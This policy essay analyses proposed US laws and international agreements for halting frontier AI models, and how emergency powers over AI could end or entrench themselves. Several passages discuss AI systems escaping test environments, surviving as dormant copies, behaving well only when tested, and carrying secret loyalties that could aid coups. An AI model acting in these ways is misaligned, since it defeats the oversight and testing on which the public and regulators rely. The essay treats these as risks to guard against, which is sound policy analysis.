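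The draft's bigger problem is that its evidence would come from evaluators whom the developers could pay. These independent evaluators would assess each developer and tell Commerce of any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Their payment could not depend on the results, and they would have to register but would not need a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also hire their own verifiers, but each verifier would need a licence, would have to show that it was independent of the industry, and could lose its licence for failing to spot a danger. Any evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and the threat of losing a licence is one of the few incentives to be strict.

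Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published policy ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects it, arguing that a draft bill anchors negotiations even if its drafters would accept more. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

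On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that goes further than the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training, but he thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to. That seems to conflict with the draft from six weeks earlier, which overrode state laws.

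The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. A fixed wait carries less risk of entrenchment than an emergency order because it applies automatically, so officials have no declaration to prolong. Whoever decides which models are "much stronger" would still have considerable discretion, and companies would lobby hard over the definition.

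The embedded evaluators could matter more to an emergency body than the speed limit. Officials who depend on the developer for information may learn of a danger too late, but if they are the only ones who have it, they can claim that the danger never ends. Evaluators who work inside a company but report outside it could address both problems, provided they report to Congress as well as to the department that issues the orders.

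*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy in October 2025, meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that it could afford and smaller rivals could not, from a regulator that would come to depend on its advice. The concern is reasonable, given that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to promote the technology it oversaw.

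The charge fits Anthropic's draft bill better than Amodei's November plan. The draft would have let developers pay lightly regulated evaluators and made it harder for officials to act against Anthropic's own models. The plan's speed limit would mostly slow down whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic has reason to think it may be that company. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. But a company that helps write a definition knows what it covers, and Anthropic may have needed the extra time anyway.

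### The commonest gaps

The table compares the June controls with the two bills that would let a federal official halt a model.

| | June export controls | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce's view of the security risk from foreign access | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for the first order | A covered incident outside testing |
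| Duration | 18 days, at the department's choice | 45 days, then 90 | No limit |
| Who renews | Nobody has to | Commerce secretary, on a fresh finding, any number of times | Nobody has to |
| Who reviews | No hearing beforehand; little scope for a court challenge | Hearing in the department; a court once the order is final | Homeland security secretary; an appeals court if the company files within 60 days |
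| Who holds the power | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| What ends an order | The secretary withdraws it | Expiry, or the secretary when the stated criteria are met | No set procedure |

Neither bill has a sunset clause for the emergency power itself. Under section 8 each order would expire, but the secretary could still be issuing them in 2050 under definitions from 2026. If Congress added a sunset clause, it would have to decide whether the rule that section 8 is the only route should expire too. If the rule expired with the power, officials could go back to export controls the next day. If it survived, no federal official could stop a catastrophic model until Congress acted. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with the Defense Production Act and exempted the act's ban on wage and price controls from the sunset. For AI, the rule could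 outlast the power by a fixed period, such as six months, to give Congress time to act before officials could use export controls again.

Neither bill requires Congress to vote to continue an order. Requiring a vote on every order would be impractical, but it would be more reasonable for orders that have lasted a year. By then the secretary would have had plenty of time to persuade legislators, and an order that still needed renewing would be close to a permanent ban.

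Both bills rely on a single official whom the president can dismiss. The homeland security secretary would also have to act through the head of the federal cyber defence agency, a post that still has no confirmed holder. The departments with the final say also have other priorities. The Commerce Department promotes the American AI industry as well as restricting it, so it could be slow to act against a national champion or rush to act against a company that has annoyed the White House.

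Neither bill requires an inquiry after an emergency ends. Under section 8, the committees would get each order within three days and the public would see redacted final orders, but the secretary would not have to publish provisional orders or his refusals to lift an order. A short, mistaken suspension could therefore leave almost no public trace. Canada's rule requiring an inquiry within 60 days would fix this, and it would add little work if emergency orders are as rare as supporters expect.

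Informal requests like the one to OpenAI fall outside both bills. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer sue over an unauthorised restriction, but a developer that agrees to a request is unlikely to sue. Officials could therefore avoid findings, deadlines and reports by asking informally, and companies would have good reason to agree after seeing Anthropic lose two models for 18 days.

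## What changes when the thing being controlled is AI?

Byron Price could end press censorship on the day of victory because everyone knew that Japan had surrendered. An AI emergency will have no such clear end. If officials halt a model because it might help somebody build a biological weapon, the danger will not end on a particular day, and few people outside the AI companies could tell whether it had ended. AI also differs from steel or newspapers because the officials controlling it could use it for their own ends.

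### Ending by date and ending by condition

An end date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the danger. American price controls expired on schedule in 1946 while prices were still under pressure to rise. A condition for ending the power follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and that person can keep the power in place by always saying no. The UN's trade sanctions on Iraq had conditions and no end date, and they lasted almost thirteen years.

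A condition for lifting a suspension is harder to judge when it requires a very low failure rate. Suppose officials suspend a model because it escaped from its test environment in 2 percent of runs. After the developer repairs it, testers run the new version 300 times without an escape. A standard statistical rule says that zero failures in n runs give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1 percent here. At a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 10,000 escapes daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. That is practical for tasks that take seconds but very expensive for tasks that take days.

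"Safe" is too vague to measure, but testers can check a standard such as "no escapes in three million runs of a specified test." Legislators or the agency would have to choose the number, preferably before any company's product depended on it. The test also has to resemble real use, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in the test and badly in use, and more runs without an escape would not reveal the difference. The agency could publish the pass mark and withhold some of the test cases, as examiners do.

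A condition for ending emergency powers is harder to set when an AI system has already escaped, because nobody can prove that no dormant copies remain. Repeated searches can still lower the estimated chance that one does. Suppose searchers think there is a 50 percent chance that a copy survives, and that each weekly search would find a surviving copy 30 percent of the time. The chance of missing a real copy in ten searches is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so ten searches that find nothing lower the chance that a copy survives from 50 percent to about 3 percent. This result depends on the 30 percent figure. If the searches cannot detect a dormant copy, finding nothing is not evidence that it is gone, however many weeks they continue. Officials who wanted to keep their powers could dispute the quality of the searches indefinitely, so the law should require them to estimate the detection rate before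 the searches begin.

The safest arrangement gives an order both a condition for ending it and an expiry date. Meeting the condition can end the order early, and if the condition proves impossible to meet, officials must still make a fresh finding by the expiry date. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does this with 90-day orders and stated criteria, though the secretary who issued the order judges whether the developer has met the criteria.

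### Who could certify that the danger has passed?

Few people are qualified to replace the secretary as judge. The best estimate of their number comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted AI researchers to see whether governments could police a ban on some of their work. Six developers listed a total of 2,708 people as contributors to their models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds were critical to the most advanced work.

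A pool that small makes a research ban easier to check but also raises the risk of capture. An emergency body with 200 technical staff drawn from the leading companies would need one in 25 of those 5,000 people. Its staff would be judging former colleagues, and many would expect to work with them again. The risk is lower for testing, which needs more common skills than building a frontier model. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, so universities could supply many of the testers.

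The companies also hold most of the evidence, and self-regulation would leave them to judge it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that top executives convened by President Trump in September signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

A certifier close to the company may declare a model safe too early, while one who works for the emergency body may do so too late, because officials get more blame for a disaster than for a needless delay. To address this, MIRI's draft agreement would let medium-sized training runs start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. Inspectors would be unlikely to go easy on a rival country's companies, but they could withhold approval for reasons unrelated to safety.

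A national law could borrow a method from commercial arbitration. The developer would choose one laboratory, the agency would choose another, and those two would choose a third. The order would end if two of the three reported that the model met the stated condition. This would stop either side from deciding the outcome through one friendly laboratory, although it would work poorly if all the good laboratories depended on the same few companies for money.

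### A body that can use what it controls

Most earlier crisis bodies controlled things that were of little use for seizing power. The Office of Price Administration could ration sugar, but controlling sugar did not help its officials spy on their opponents. Even the Atomic Energy Commission could not have used nuclear weapons for surveillance or to plan a political campaign. An AI body would need access to the strongest models to test them, and those models could help with both.

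*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains why this access matters. Even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people may refuse if a leader asks too much of them. The report argues that if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, it could do much of this work, so a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help.

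Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and coups could happen in established democracies too.

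An emergency body could create exclusive access unintentionally. Suppose it suspends the four strongest models but lets a few security officials keep using one of them. The public is safer from the models, but those officials now have an ability nobody else has. Secret loyalties are also a risk, because an agency that can order a repair to a model's behaviour could also ask for an undisclosed change. The developer's engineers would have to cooperate, and one of them might tell a journalist, but fewer engineers would know if AI systems wrote most of the code.

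How soon this matters depends on which abilities AI develops first. Hacking is the nearest, since the Mythos model that the Commerce Department restricted in June was unusually good at it. Taking over a country also requires physical force, which still depends heavily on soldiers. An emergency body that abused its access today would be more likely to spy on rivals or protect its own position than to overthrow a government. That would be enough to entrench it, just as J. Edgar Hoover kept his job for 48 years partly because presidents feared what was in his files.

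Governments should still have an oversight body. Davidson and colleagues also worry about the leaders of AI companies and recommend more government oversight of frontier projects. They want auditors to check systems for secret loyalties, companies to share their strongest systems with several groups of users, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Without any oversight body, company leaders would keep their exclusive access to the strongest systems, and fewer people would be watching them.

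The emergency body can test models without using them for other purposes. An emergency order that stops public use of a model could also stop government use, except for testing, and an auditor outside the executive could keep a record of every test. Officials would then lose a useful tool whenever they issued an order, which would give them a reason to lift it. But a country under attack by one AI system may need the best available model for its defence. A law could allow that use if officials reported it to the legislature's review committee within a day.

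### Staff who cannot refuse

Subordinates have checked several past abuses of power. South Korean soldiers were reluctant to use force against the National Assembly in December 2024, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the bulk collection of phone records. An emergency body that used AI agents to read intercepted data, pick targets and draft orders would rely on far fewer people who could resist or expose its abuses.

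In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2026) describes how the government could lose a check on illegal orders if AI replaces its staff. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and less legal protection than the president, so they have strong reasons to resist illegal orders. Unless a law requires otherwise, officials could build AI systems that always obey and that would not fear prosecution or worry about their reputations after leaving government.

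O'Keefe wants the riskiest government uses of AI to require Congress's approval in advance. Congress would list government functions, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments at home, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of them, the president would have to send Congress its technical description, its test results and rules for who may operate it and why. Congress could then negotiate changes and vote. The government could still build and test prototypes without this approval, and simpler, specialised AI systems would be exempt.

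The idea resembles the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, but the approval would be an ordinary law that both chambers pass and the president signs. O'Keefe argues that the Senate confirms only the top officials because it can't vet everybody, but if a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

The default ban suits American law after *INS v. Chadha*, because Congress would not have to act to stop a bad deployment. But O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress might block good systems along with bad ones. Long delays would be most harmful for an emergency body, so it would have to get its tools approved before a crisis.

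Approval would create a new risk of entrenchment, because once Congress had authorised a system, removing the authorisation would take another law, which the president could veto. O'Keefe suggests sunset clauses for particularly risky systems. They should be standard for an emergency body, because the system might well be easier to keep than the staff it replaced. The businessmen at the War Industries Board had other jobs to return to, and an AI system would not. But it would also have no career to defend, so the main resistance to shutting it down would probably come from its suppliers and the officials it served.

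Human staff were never a dependable check. Telegraph company employees helped with the SHAMROCK surveillance programme for almost thirty years, and government lawyers withheld evidence from the Supreme Court about the removal of Japanese Americans. A well-designed AI system could do better by refusing every illegal order and keeping a complete record. O'Keefe has argued that governments should use only "law-following" AI, but thinks this is not enough, since the law has gaps and a clever system will be good at finding them. As SHAMROCK shows, the system would also need some way to learn that what its superiors called routine was illegal.

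### A permanent regulator or repeated emergencies?

New models will always need evaluating, so some people prefer a permanent regulator to a series of emergency bodies. The most ambitious American proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent US politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced the plan on 3 September.

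*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to enforce it. The agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that is built. Other advanced AI development would pause until the agency was running and had set rules for safe development and for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

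The pause would end once the rules exist, which outsiders could check. AI companies would also have strong reason to press the agency to write them quickly. But the agency would control how fast it worked, and opponents of AI could prolong the pause by withholding the agency's funding or blocking the confirmation of its head.

Sanders's earlier draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. This condition is more troubling because anyone who wanted to keep the moratorium would have reason to oppose the safety law. Either chamber could extend the temporary measure indefinitely by not passing the law, and a president with enough allies to sustain a veto could do so by vetoing it.

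A flat ban can concentrate less power than a licensing system, because nobody has the authority to grant exceptions to friends. That advantage depends on a precise definition of what is banned. The Sanders and Casar summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale arguably qualify. The head of the agency would then decide in practice which existing products were illegal. That is a very wide power for one official, whom the president can dismiss and the expert board could advise but not overrule.

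Good evidence supports the fear that a narrow regulator would grow. Congress kept widening the Defense Production Act, and agencies created by statute are hard to close. But a country without a regulator still takes emergency measures, such as the export controls of June 2026. Each improvised measure sets a precedent for the next, and the officials responsible may have nobody experienced to tell them when the danger has passed.

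The Federal Aviation Administration's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best example for supporters of a permanent regulator. The agency's inspectors had decades of knowledge about aircraft, and AI regulators will not have comparable knowledge of AI for some time. That is a reason to start building the permanent staff early, but also to wait until it is clear which powers they need before making those powers lasting.

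Some bills in Congress separate these steps. The Great American AI Act would formally establish CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, within the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. A 2025 Senate bill would set up a testing programme and give the secretary in charge 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress. The programme would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. Collecting evidence before designing the regulator is sensible, but the department running the programme would also write the recommendation, so it would be unlikely to propose giving the work to another body.

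On balance, a permanent office that tests models and collects incident reports seems safer than improvising in each emergency, as long as the office cannot halt anything by itself. If it grew, it would mostly gather more information, which is a real privacy risk but leaves companies and voters free to act. An office with permanent power to halt models could grow to the point of deciding which companies stay in business.

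### Halting AI by international agreement

MIRI's proposal goes furthest. Its *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement states that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and required approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act covers only models above 10²⁶, a hundred times MIRI's threshold for a ban. MIRI's draft would also require countries to move any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

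The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous", potentially for decades. They leave the exact conditions open but suggest several. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring.

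Nobody can test a whole field of research the way testers can check one repaired model. Someone would have to choose the experts whose agreement counts as a consensus. Some would have careers that depended on the problem remaining unsolved, and others would be waiting to restart their companies. The halt could also make the conditions for lifting it harder to meet, since researchers might need more capable models to test whether their methods work on such models. The draft partly addresses this by letting its technical body permit larger training runs for safety evaluations.

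By default, its emergency restrictions expire but its halt continues. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, which is a good rule for an emergency power. Loosening the limits would also need both governments, so either could block the end of the halt, a power known as a reverse veto. A country that was behind in AI could use it to keep its rival from pulling ahead. Supporters could reply that lifting the halt too early might be an irreversible mistake while lifting it too late would not be, which is a strong argument if they are right about the danger.

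The technical body's reach would also have to keep growing just to hold the danger constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. To avoid this, the draft bans research that makes AI more efficient. Precedents for the ban include the "born secret" rule for atomic research, which stayed in force after the agency it was written for no longer existed.

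Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that not halting would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The comparison is fair only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon and nobody finds a milder way to share control of it. Someone who doubts either point would be weighing a certain increase in state surveillance against a concentration of private power that might not happen.

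The draft also authorises countries to act against anyone building superintelligence, by sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons, its conditions for stopping and a promise to stop once they were met. These requirements are better than those in most sanctions resolutions, which often had no usable way to end the sanctions. But the coalition's council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would review the attack by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

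The United Nations is discussing something much more modest. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, but the list has no power to halt a model.

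The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods could be valuable even without a new international authority. A government that had suspended a foreign company's model could ask evaluators from several countries to apply an agreed test, which would make it harder for its own officials to invent a new objection after each repair. The timetable looks optimistic, though, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July, was never meant to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported.

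The host of the summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, wants a simpler safeguard. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a foreign company's models, she said that the power to end access has to be a condition of the sale. If every country could switch off AI services within its own borders, nobody would control a global switch, and each government would answer to its voters for using its own. That would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from an AI agent that attacked its banks from a data centre in Texas.
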